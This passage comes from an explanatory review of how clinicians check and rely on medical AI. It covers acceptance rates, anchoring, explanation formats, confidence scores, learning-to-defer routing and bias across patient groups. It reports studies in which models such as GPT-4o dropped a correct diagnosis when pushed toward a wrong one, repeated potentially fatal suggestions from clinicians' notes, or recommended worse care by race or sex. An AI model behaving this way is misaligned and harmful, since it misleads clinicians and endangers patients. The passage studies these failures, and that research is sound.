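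The study's other data cannot replace such a test. The AI flags about 11% of scans, so if radiologists reject 18 percentage points fewer of its flags, they should diagnose about two more clots per 100 scans. No such rise was visible, but the monthly diagnosis rate varied between 7% and 14%, which is enough to hide one. The share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.3% before the AI was introduced to 5.1% afterwards, while the share who died within a year barely changed. The later period also had a much larger share of emergency scans, so neither figure isolates the AI's effect.

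The published percentages suggest that only about 26 of the patients who had a second scan within 30 days had an earlier AI flag that the radiologist had rejected. On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI agreed that 65% of these patients had no clot and that 31% had one. Some of the rejected flags may therefore have been correct, though a new clot could also have formed, and patients who return for another scan are not typical.

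The fall in rejections may not reflect changes in individual radiologists. The sites adopted the AI at different times, its interface improved, and the average radiologist worked on these scans in only about 20 separate months of the AI period.

Radiologists also differed widely in how often they rejected the AI's positive flags. Five years after the AI arrived, some rejected about half, while the median radiologist rejected almost none. Chance explains part of this spread, because some radiologists saw very few flags. The 44 with the fewest scans read just 300 between them, which would include about 32 flags, less than one each. Female radiologists rejected 12% of flags and male radiologists 18%, and experience made no clear difference.

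Acceptance also varied with how often radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's marked image, which the researchers used as a measure of engagement. The least engaged quarter of radiologists viewed the image for 8% of flags and agreed with 81% of the AI's flags. Agreement rose to 91% among those who viewed it for 26% of flags, but fell back to 81% among the most engaged, who viewed it for 45%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the least engaged radiologists bypass the AI and the most engaged ones scrutinise it. Doubt could also lead to engagement, since a radiologist who doubts a flag has more reason to look at the image. Two radiologists can therefore accept the same share of flags for different reasons.

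### How to measure calibrated trust

A single acceptance rate does not show how well a physician distinguishes good advice from bad. Suppose two physicians each disagree with an AI on 100 cases with two possible answers, and the AI is right in 70 of them. Both physicians switch to the AI's answer 70 times.

| | Physician A | Physician B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts correct advice | 63 of 70 | 49 of 70 |
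| Accepts wrong advice | 7 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Accepts advice overall | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 30% |
| Over-reliance | 23% | 70% |
| Correct final answers | 86 | 58 |

Physician B accepts 70% of the advice from an AI that is right 70% of the time, but is no better than chance at choosing which advice to accept. B gets 58 of 100 answers right and would get 70 by always following the AI. Physician A's trust is much better calibrated, but both might well get the same score on a questionnaire asking how much they trust the AI.

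Researchers therefore need to measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately. The unheeded alerts in Kenya are mainly evidence of under-reliance, while experiments with planted AI errors are designed to detect over-reliance. Measuring over-reliance also requires enough AI errors, which become rarer as AI improves. If an AI errs in 5% of cases, a physician who reviews 200 cases will see about 10 errors. If the physician would have got eight of those cases right without AI, only those eight can show over-reliance, and each one the physician gets wrong by following the AI adds 12.5 percentage points to the measured rate.

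### How radiologists weigh an AI's prediction

Researchers learn more by asking physicians for probabilities than by asking whether they accept the AI's advice, because probabilities show how far physicians change their minds, which can be compared with how far they should. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for the chest X-ray experiment that Rajpurkar described. The AI outperformed 78% of the 227 radiologists in the experiment but did not help them on average.

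The radiologists read X-rays from a set of 324 past patients, either alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. They used a slider to estimate the probability of each condition. Some read the same patient's X-rays with and without the AI, either waiting at least two weeks between readings or doing the reading without the AI first. Accuracy here means agreement with five experienced chest radiologists, who provided the reference answers.

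Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but only clinical history, which the AI did not use, made the estimates more accurate on average. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, and the best combination of the two would have outperformed 86% of them.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source of information. Their model uses odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

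log(final odds) = 0.26 × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + 0.88 × log(radiologist's own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. If the AI's evidence and the radiologist's were independent, each should get a weight of 1. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a condition at 50%, and the AI provides independent evidence with a strength of 9. The radiologist should raise the probability to 90%, but giving the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 would raise it only to 64%.

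This underweighting alone would make the AI less useful, but not harmful, because the radiologist would still move in the right direction. The harm comes from treating the AI's evidence as independent of the radiologist's own when both come from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and the AI gives this patient a 30% chance. On its own, that is evidence for the condition. But the radiologist has already noticed a shadow on the X-ray, and the AI usually gives patients with such a shadow 60%. The 30% prediction should therefore make the radiologist less suspicious, but a radiologist who overlooks the overlap becomes more suspicious.

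The results fit this explanation. The AI made radiologists more accurate when it gave a condition a very low probability or when the radiologist was unsure. It made them less accurate when the probability it gave was in the middle range or when they had been confident that a condition was absent. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, most cases should go to either the radiologist or the AI alone.

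In a survey at the end of the experiment, only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate, and only 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice. Most of them apparently considered the AI accurate but gave it about a quarter of the weight they should have. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI advice, also found that people gave the advice too little weight, though its estimates suggest that those who believed the AI was more accurate gave it more.

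Results varied widely around the average, and 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Martin in which radiologists with a better sense of their own accuracy gained more. That makes sense, because radiologists deciding when to defer to the AI need to know when they are likely to be wrong as well as when the AI is.

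The AI was an academic model published in 2019, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers. But the radiologists were about as accurate as those who originally diagnosed the patients, so carelessness probably does not explain the result.

### How trust changes with use

The radiologists in that experiment studied 50 examples of the AI's output beforehand and then used it in at most a few sessions. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, explain that results from early use may not last because people may grow complacent, tire of alerts or learn when the AI is reliable. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, just over half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

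They divide the effect of AI into parts. Suppose researchers measure the accuracy of similar physicians six months after a hospital introduces an AI:

| Previous six months | This case | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | Without AI | 70% |
| Without AI | With AI | 80% |
| With AI | With AI | 74% |
| With AI | Without AI | 65% |

The immediate effect, on physicians using the AI for the first time, is a gain of 10 points. The habituation effect, which compares experienced users with first-time users, is a loss of 6 points. Together they make up the global effect, a gain of 4 points, which is what the hospital gets from continued use. The skilling effect, which compares experienced users who lose access to the AI with physicians who never had it, is in this case a loss of 5 points. The Polish colonoscopy study tried to measure something similar.

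A one-session experiment would measure the gain of 10 points but miss the decline. It could also underestimate the benefit, since a gain of 2 points in the first session might grow to 12 if physicians gradually learned which of the AI's answers to trust.

A longer trial may not solve the problem. In many trials, each physician has the AI for some cases and not for others, chosen at random. After six months, such a trial would find 74% accuracy with the AI and 65% without it. That gain of 9 points is more than twice the true gain of 4, because using the AI has made the physicians worse at the cases they handle without it.

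Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some clinicians the AI throughout and others never, while the rest start or stop using it at different times. At any point, researchers could compare new users with people who have never had it, experienced users with new ones, and people who have just lost access with those who never had it. If a hospital used this design to study the lung-clot tool and also had the scans checked independently, it could find out whether radiologists experienced with the tool accept more of the correct flags, more of the false ones, or both.

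This framework assumes that the AI stays the same throughout the trial. In a hospital, an update may fix faults that a radiologist has learned to expect or introduce new ones, so the radiologist may then trust the AI too little or too much.

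## Which ways of working make the clinician's check effective?

A hospital can change how well clinicians catch an AI's errors without changing the AI, by choosing whether the clinician or the AI answers first, what the clinician sees along with the AI's answer, and which cases a clinician reviews. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from experiments. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of what makes AI advice more or less useful to clinicians, and only two took place in real clinics.

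### Who answers first

The trial by Everett and colleagues compared using AI for a first opinion with using it for a second opinion. In December 2024 and January 2025, 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, spent an hour on up to six written cases. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its analysis with the physician's. Graders who did not know where each answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

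| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with their usual resources | 75% |
| Physicians with AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Physicians with AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The paper also gives the AI's median score, 89.5%. The 90% in its abstract is probably this median rounded up, though the abstract doesn't name the measure.

Both groups clearly beat usual resources. However, the 75% score for usual resources comes from the second-opinion group's own answers before they saw the AI's, so that group's 7-point gain may partly reflect a second look at the case. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (confidence interval from 1.7 points worse to 7.6 points better with AI first), and the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians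 who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second (1.1 to 16). This was a secondary result, so it needs repeating.

The 2023 trial by Goh and colleagues used the same cases and scoring, but access to GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by only 2 points. Everett and colleagues credit their structured workflow for the improvement in their trial. A facilitator also showed every physician in their trial how to paste the whole case into the system, which may have helped. These physicians were also more used to chatbots. Only 8% had never used one, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

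Physicians risk anchoring whether they see the AI's analysis before or after giving their own answer. The trial could not measure how far physicians who saw the AI's list first anchored on it, because they had not already given an answer. Answering first did not fully protect the other group. After they saw the AI's analysis, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, stayed the same in 83 and fell in 12 (8%). Eleven of the 12 falls were by one point out of four.

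When physicians answer first, their answers can anchor the AI's. Physicians in the second-opinion group pasted in their own answers along with the case, and GPT-4 was instructed to analyse the case before considering them. In 48% of 29 sampled cases, GPT-4's list still contained all three of the physician's diagnoses. Lists that GPT-4 had written without seeing any physician's answers contained all three of the same physicians' diagnoses in only 3%. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample covered only two of the six cases, but the gap in diagnoses is far too large to be due to chance. A physician who finds all three of their diagnoses on the AI's list may take this as confirmation when the AI has only repeated them.

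Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published cases, first with the case alone and then with a clinician's notes added. When the notes included the correct diagnosis, the models listed it 20.4 percentage points more often, partly because they could copy it. When the notes left it out, the models listed it 5.4 points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the models got worse when the clinician's own list lacked the right diagnosis, which is when a clinician most needs a second opinion.

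Clinicians cannot reliably tell whether their diagnosis or the model's is correct by arguing with the model. GPT-4o always switched to the correct diagnosis when given an argument for it, but it also gave up a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when given an argument for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with extended reasoning gave up only 6–7% of its correct diagnoses, but it accepted only about 27% of valid corrections.

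Lopez and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy in three models by adding a statement that the clinician was not confident in their own reasoning, while keeping the benefit of expert notes. They also ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. With this filter, models repeated 5% of the potentially fatal suggestions in the clinician's notes, down from 32%, but they also lost about a fifth of the helpful ones.

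A simpler remedy is to get the AI's answer before it receives the clinician's. Software can do this even if the clinician answers first, by sending the AI only the case. If it also hides the AI's answer until the clinician has written one, neither can anchor on the other at the start.

Clinicians who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer may still converge on that answer afterwards. In the heart-sound study, physicians who judged first were no better at rejecting a failing AI's advice. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* compared two groups diagnosing 82 endocrine cases. Five junior specialists made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answers, while three other junior specialists and three residents had the answers from the start. Accuracy was similar among the specialists. Those who judged first ranked the correct diagnosis first in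 48–56% of cases, compared with 45–60% for those who did not. But those who judged first ended up closer to the AI. In 6–15% of their cases, either the physician or the AI was right and the other was wrong, compared with 12–37% for physicians who had the AI throughout. Anchoring would predict the opposite, but the groups were too small to rule out differences between the individuals.

The evidence slightly favours showing clinicians a good AI's answer early, if accuracy is the only concern. The main advantage of having them answer first is that it leaves a record of what they would have decided without the AI.

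### What kind of explanation helps

Written explanations made wrong advice more persuasive to laypeople in the skin study, but other formats may work better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and a CT or MRI scan, and the researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

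| What the radiologist saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI (points) | Radiologists who gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was clearly more than chance. The ranges in the last column separate cases where GPT-4's explanation was sound from cases where it was also wrong.

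Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists judge GPT-4's advice, whereas a list of five possible diagnoses looks complete and discourages them from considering others. The list seems to have misled radiologists, but the reasoning did not make them noticeably better at rejecting errors. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning followed it about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis.

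Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning also received better advice, because GPT-4's answer in that format was correct in three more of the 20 cases than the top diagnosis on its list. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference. However, the advantage was no longer significant among cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. Radiologists were correct in 94% of those cases with the reasoning and 96% with the list. These percentages are consistent with a subset of only eight cases. GPT-4 was probably right in most of them, so the comparison shows little about how radiologists handle its errors.

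In other studies, explanations did not reliably improve performance. Of the 13 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues that measured performance with and without explanations, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. Explanations of the particular case worked better than general descriptions of how the model works.

Senior and junior clinicians may use an AI's explanations differently. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) gave 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians a tool that charts a patient's risk over time and lets the clinician open the data behind it. Senior clinicians explored the data more and used it to challenge the AI, while junior ones used the display to organise their own analysis. With the tool, clinicians felt less mental strain and more confidence but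 were no more accurate, and the added confidence could make errors harder to catch.

### Showing how sure the AI is

A confidence score could help clinicians decide which answers to check most carefully. For this to work, the score must be calibrated, so that answers scored 90% are right about 90% of the time, and clinicians must respond to it sensibly. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies of how clinicians respond. In one, confidence scores improved diagnosis overall, but performance fell when the AI reported high certainty, possibly because clinicians stopped checking. In the other, explanations of uncertain advice helped experts but not less experienced clinicians.

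Research on AI users in general suggests that whether people accept an AI's advice depends more on the accuracy they observe than on the confidence it states. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites work by Rechkemmer and Yin for this finding, and also reports that hedged language made people accept less advice without making them more accurate. If information about the AI's confidence is too complex, clinicians may ignore it and treat the output as simply right or wrong, according to *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026).

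Explaining why the AI is uncertain may help clinicians check its answers. In a small survey of experts reported in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), uncertainty scores alone did not prevent overconfidence in the AI. Adding reasons raised the experts' confidence in correct answers and lowered it in wrong answers marked as uncertain. The effect was mixed for wrong answers marked as certain, which are the most dangerous.

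Another option is to show clinicians only the suggestions the AI is confident about. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) argues for this because every suggestion takes the clinician time to verify. Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and it is confident in 700 cases and right in 679 of those. Showing only the confident suggestions reduces the number of wrong ones from 100 to 21. But it also hides 221 correct suggestions, many of them in difficult cases where the clinician could have used the help.

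At the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Rajpurkar proposed showing the AI's advice only when the clinician is unsure. This fits the chest X-ray experiment, in which radiologists gained most from it when they were in doubt. But a clinician who is confident but wrong would never see the advice that could correct them.

### Deciding which cases a clinician sees

So far, the clinician has had to judge when to rely on the AI. In "learning to defer", a separate model makes that choice. Developers train it on past cases for which they know the AI's answer, the clinician's answer and the truth. For each new case, it estimates A, the chance that the AI is right, and C, the chance that the clinician is right. It sends the case to the clinician if:

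C − A > t

Here t is the smallest gain in accuracy that justifies the clinician's time. If t is 0.02, the hospital would accept up to two extra errors per 100 cases to spare clinicians from reading those cases. *MPD²-Router* (2026) traces the idea to 2018 and cites a 2023 system, CoDoC, that improved accuracy and reduced workload in tests on medical screening.

Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, add the option of sending the case to a clinician along with the AI's advice. If G is the chance that a clinician with advice is right, the model picks the largest of A, C − t and G − t. With t at 0.02, it would handle three hypothetical X-rays like this:

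| X-ray | AI alone (A) | Clinician alone (C) | Clinician with AI (G) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lungs | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | AI alone |
| Implant hiding part of the lung | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.84 | Clinician alone |
| Faint fracture | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.94 | Clinician with AI |

If a clinician reads all three X-rays with the AI's advice, the average chance of a correct answer is 92%. Hiding the advice on the second X-ray, where it would mislead the clinician, raises the average to 94%.

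Sun and colleagues tested this on radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, radiologists alone 91.9%, and radiologists with AI 92.3%. Ordinary learning to defer scored 92.0%, the same as the AI alone. With the third option, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and the model sent 38.2% of decisions to radiologists.

This large gain needs confirmation. Different radiologists had read different X-rays, so the researchers pooled their answers into one composite radiologist, and a model that suits the composite may not suit any real radiologist. The 97.5% figure is also the best result from the many versions of the deferral model they tried. Tests on two larger sets of X-rays also favoured the third option, but the researchers had to simulate both the AI's answers and those of radiologists with AI.

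The model made a separate decision for each of 14 possible findings on an X-ray. It did just as well when given only the name of the finding, without the image or the AI's answer. The benefit therefore seems to come from assigning each kind of finding to the reader who judges it best, which a hospital could do with a fixed rule, rather than from recognising difficult X-rays. The model would also save less work than the 38.2% suggests, because that share is about five of the 14 findings, and a radiologist who judges five findings still has to open the X-ray.

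Rajpurkar and Topol's 2025 proposal for radiology divides the work between radiologists and AI by role. Rajpurkar told RSNA, "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves." The proposal describes two ways to split the work on a single scan, in addition to the case allocation model that AuntMinnie reports they favoured. The AI can prepare the patient's history from the record before the radiologist interprets the scan, or the radiologist can interpret it first and the AI can then draft the report and suggest follow-up. A trauma centre might have AI go first on overnight chest X-rays and the doctor go first when teaching residents.

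When the work is split, the radiologist no longer has to weigh the AI's answer to the same question against their own. Splitting the work also fits the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that people and AI did better when each handled a separate part of a task. But errors can pass from one stage to the next. If the AI's summary omits an earlier cancer, the radiologist may read the scan as if the patient had never had cancer. The editorial, as quoted in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, says only that a division of labour "might provide more reliable results", and it calls for pilot programmes to test this.

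### Training, feedback and time

Little evidence supports teaching clinicians about AI in general. Jackson and colleagues found one study in which such teaching did not change clinicians' trust. In two others, clinicians who knew more about AI performed no better or did worse. Lopez and colleagues suggest training clinicians on how the particular model they use tends to behave, such as how readily it changes its answer when a clinician disagrees, but they did not test this.

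Feedback on real cases seems more promising, since people respond more to accuracy they have observed than to accuracy they have only been told about. The coaching at Penda Health included feedback, but it encouraged clinicians to act on alerts rather than teaching them to spot bad ones. Feedback in ordinary practice is also one-sided. A radiologist who accepts a false flag usually finds out when further tests are negative, but one who accepts a false all-clear may never hear what happened to the patient.

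Clinicians also need time to use what they have learned. Physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial spent more than ten minutes on each case in either order. A clinician who must approve 100 outputs in an hour has 36 seconds for each. If a hospital cannot provide more time, it can concentrate clinicians' time on the riskiest cases, as the MASAI trial did with its second readers.

### What a hospital should log

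Individual clinicians see too few cases to notice that an AI is getting worse or that it fails one group of patients. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to spot these problems. For each case, a hospital should record the AI's output and version, the clinician's final decision, the reason for any override, the time spent, and who the clinician and patient were. It should add the confirmed diagnosis when one becomes available.

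Like an acceptance rate, the number of overrides means little on its own. In this hypothetical log, clinicians override 6% of the AI's outputs for both groups of patients:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI outputs reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| AI errors | 50 | 100 |
| Overrides | 60 | 60 |
| Overrides that corrected an error | 40 | 30 |
| Overrides that replaced a correct answer | 20 | 30 |
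| AI errors that clinicians accepted | 10 | 70 |
| Errors after review | 30 | 100 |
| Median time per case | 90 seconds | 50 seconds |

Review removes 20 errors in Group 1 and none in Group 2, where clinicians introduce as many errors as they correct. The shorter time is a warning sign, but it could also mean the cases were simpler.

A hospital that examined only the overrides would miss the 70 errors that clinicians accepted in Group 2. To find them, it also needs blind checks of some accepted outputs. A random sample of 200 of the 940 outputs accepted in Group 2 would contain about 15 errors, compared with about two in Group 1.

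A hospital can also use the log to check whether the AI is changing clinicians' minds for better or worse. It could adopt two measures from the endocrine study. The correction rate is the share of initially wrong diagnoses that physicians corrected after seeing the AI's answer, and the misleading rate is the share of initially correct diagnoses that they changed to wrong ones. Both require the clinician's first answer. Where clinicians normally see the AI's answer first, the hospital could hide it in a random sample of cases until they have recorded their own.

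Figures for individual clinicians take longer to become reliable, because each clinician sees so few AI errors. A clinician who sees five errors a month and catches 80% on average would catch all five in about a third of months, and three or fewer in about a quarter. Hospitals therefore need to combine many months of data before they judge how well a clinician catches errors, and start collecting again when an update changes the AI.

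## Does a clinician's review correct bias in the AI?

If an AI misses more disease in one group of patients than in another, clinicians' review narrows the performance gap if they catch enough of the errors in that group. How many they can catch depends partly on the source of the bias, because examining the patient reveals only some of the AI's errors.

### How an AI comes to serve groups unequally

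Some AI systems learn from data that leave out certain patients. Redness is a main sign of infection, burns and early pressure sores, but on dark skin it often looks purple, brown or grey, as *CAMEO* (2026) explains. Most image collections for wound care and skin cancer contain mainly lighter skin, so models trained on them get few examples of disease on darker skin. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, which pooled 18 studies, found that AI tended to be more accurate on lighter skin. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised the first AI device for detecting skin cancer in primary care but, according to *Man, Machine, or Both?*, warned that data on the device's sensitivity for darker skin were limited.

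Bias can also enter through the labels, the answers an AI learns to reproduce. Doctors underdiagnose eczema on dark skin, or rate it as milder than it is, because redness is harder to see there. If developers use those doctors' records as labels, the AI learns to make the same mistakes. It will also appear accurate when tested against those records, because they contain the same mistakes.

Developers may also train an AI to predict something easy to measure instead of what they want to know. The best-known example is a commercial risk score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues analysed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this type to about 200 million people a year. The score was meant to identify patients with the greatest health needs, but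 it predicted future costs. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A score like this can be biased even if its predictions are perfect. Suppose a health system spends $10,000 a year on a white patient and $7,500 on an equally sick Black patient. An algorithm that predicts both amounts exactly will rank the white patient higher, and comparing its predictions with actual spending will show no error. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* points out that these programmes have few places, so a patient who is ranked lower may not get the extra care.

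Doctors had input on only some patients. Longterm Wiki reports that patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, while the programme considered those from the 55th to the 96th with their doctor's input. A doctor could argue for a patient in the middle band whose score was too low, but patients below the 55th percentile never came up for review. Doctors may also have seen no reason to object, since *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that they may not have known that a Black patient's low score could reflect past under-treatment. The paper also notes that Obermeyer and colleagues studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the size of the bias may differ elsewhere.

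A clinician's review is probably most useful when the AI's training data left out some patients. For example, a dermatologist can look at a rash and see that the AI has missed it. If the training labels repeat doctors' underdiagnosis, the reviewing doctor may well make the same mistake. A score that uses healthcare costs to estimate need is even harder to question, because a patient who has received little care also has a thin medical record, which seems to confirm the low score.

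### How review changes the gap

Suppose an AI finds 90% of cases of a disease in group A and 75% in group B. Clinicians accept 95% of its correct findings in both groups and find some of the cases it misses. The table shows the share of cases that the clinicians and the AI find together.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90% | 75% | 15 |
| Clinicians rescue 30% of misses in both groups | 88.5% | 78.8% | 9.8 |
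| Clinicians rescue 30% in A and 10% in B | 88.5% | 73.8% | 14.8 |
| Clinicians rescue 30% in A and 69% in B | 88.5% | 88.5% | 0 |

If s is the share of cases the AI finds and r is the share of its misses that clinicians rescue, the team finds:

0.95s + r(1 − s)

If clinicians catch the same share r of the AI's misses in both groups, the gap between the groups after review is (0.95 − r) times the AI's own gap. With r at 30% and an AI gap of 15 points, that is 0.65 × 15, or about 10 points. Review narrows the gap here because the AI misses more cases in group B, which leaves more for clinicians to catch. But if they catch only 10% of the misses in group B and still catch 30% in group A, the gap is almost as large as the AI's own. To close it, they would have to catch more than twice the share of misses in group B that they catch in group A.

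The gap can narrow even when care gets worse. If clinicians caught none of the cases the AI missed but wrongly rejected some of its correct findings, both groups would be worse off than with the AI alone. The gap would still shrink slightly, to 14.3 points, because the AI makes more correct findings in group A, so clinicians would wrongly reject more there.

Improving the AI can be easier than improving the review. If developers raised the AI's detection rate in group B from 75% to 85%, and clinicians still caught 30% of the cases it missed, the gap would fall to about 3 points. With the original AI, clinicians would have to catch 56% of the missed cases in group B to get the same result.

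Clinicians can also create a gap in detection between groups when the AI has none. Suppose the AI finds 90% of cases in both group A and group B, and clinicians catch 30% of the cases it misses in each. If they accept 95% of its correct findings in group A but only 85% in group B, perhaps because they are less familiar with how the disease looks in group B, the team finds 88.5% of cases in group A and 79.5% in group B.

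### Skin disease on light and dark skin

The largest experiment on this question had a similar result. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians, among others, from 39 countries. The physicians typed up to three diagnoses for each photograph of a skin disease, then saw an AI's suggestion and could revise their answers. The main version of the AI was right 47% of the time and about equally accurate on light and dark skin.

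On eight main diseases, the AI raised the accuracy of primary care physicians' leading diagnosis from 13% to 22%, and that of dermatologists from 27% to 36%. Without AI, physicians were about 3 percentage points less accurate on dark skin. With AI, this gap grew by 5 points among primary care physicians but did not clearly change among dermatologists. About a third of the photographs showed dark skin, so these figures imply that primary care physicians' accuracy rose from roughly 14% to 25% on light skin and from 11% to 17% on dark skin. Patients with dark skin would still benefit from the AI, but only about half as much as patients with light skin.

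The gap probably widened because primary care physicians made less use of the AI's correct suggestions on dark skin, since the AI was right about equally often on both skin tones. Over-reliance does not explain it, because when the AI was wrong, physicians replaced a correct leading diagnosis with its suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. Groh and colleagues suggest that primary care physicians did not know enough about dark skin to rule out the alternatives. Two-thirds of them said they had too little training in diagnosing skin disease in patients who are not white, compared with a third of dermatologists. Primary care physicians whose patients were mostly or all white were also 7 percentage points less likely to include the correct diagnosis in their top three on dark skin.

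In this experiment, the AI was about equally accurate for both groups, and the gap appeared once a primary care physician made the decision. But the physicians had a harder task, because they typed their answers freely without knowing which diseases to expect, while the AI chose among nine categories. They also could not examine the patient or ask about symptoms, as they could in a clinic.

The more recent skin study by Xu and colleagues weakly suggests the opposite, that AI narrows the gap in accuracy between light and dark skin. Half of its photographs showed dark skin. With AI, primary care physicians' accuracy rose from about 14% to 34% on light skin and from about 9% to 32% on dark skin, narrowing the gap from 4.6 percentage points to 2.9. But neither gap was clearly different from zero. With AI, the physicians' true accuracy on dark skin could have been anywhere from about 8 points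 lower than on light skin to 2 points higher. Among laypeople, AI reduced the gap from 3.3 points to 1.7.

Xu and colleagues think the AI's accuracy explains why the two studies differ. Their AI was right about 79% of the time. They report that the gap narrowed in the earlier experiment when physicians used a second version of the AI, which Groh and colleagues had artificially improved to 84% accuracy. This explanation is plausible because physicians who cannot judge a rash themselves have to rely on the AI's track record. In the earlier experiment, physicians learned the right answer after every photograph, so they could see how often the AI was correct. On photographs where both versions made the same suggestion, primary care physicians changed their answers 61% of the time with the better version and 54% with the weaker one. Still, the studies used different sets of diseases, and a more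 accurate AI has not yet clearly narrowed the gap among physicians.

### Race and sex in advice from language models

Researchers disagree about how much an LLM's advice changes with a patient's race or sex. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* describes a study in which LLMs recommended better treatment for white patients than for Black patients with identical clinical information. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* systematically reviews 11 studies of racial and ethnic bias, which had mixed results. In one, GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging less often for patients from underrepresented groups, while another found no significant difference in its diagnostic accuracy. Bias also varies between models and tasks. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports tests of three Chinese models, and one of them, Qwen, suggested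 that women needed less pain medication.

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested how such advice affects physicians. They showed 50 US physicians a video of a patient with possible heart trouble, randomly assigning each physician to see either a white man or a Black woman follow the same script. The physicians answered four questions about risk and treatment, consulted GPT-4's advice and could then change their answers.

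| Patient in the video | Correct before advice | Correct after advice | Gain, out of four questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% | 0.72 |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% | 0.70 |

The gains were almost identical, so the trial found no sign that GPT-4's advice added bias. But the advice did not remove the existing difference. Physicians scored about 15 points higher with the Black woman both before and after it, the reverse of what an earlier study with the same videos had found. Goh and colleagues could not explain this, but suggested that physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching them.

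The trial had only 25 physicians in each group and used a single case, so it could have missed a moderate effect. It varied race and sex together, so it cannot separate their effects. It also could not test whether physicians correct biased advice, because GPT-4's prepared answers were the same for both patients. Repeated checks during the study had found that GPT-4's suggestions did not change with the patient's stated race or gender.

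The skin experiments have a similar limit, since both used an AI designed to be about equally accurate across skin tones. All three studies therefore measured whether physicians make equal use of good advice for different patients, which is easier than noticing that the advice is worse for some of them. The JAMA experiment on chest X-rays comes closest to testing the harder task, and its deliberately biased models made clinicians less accurate.

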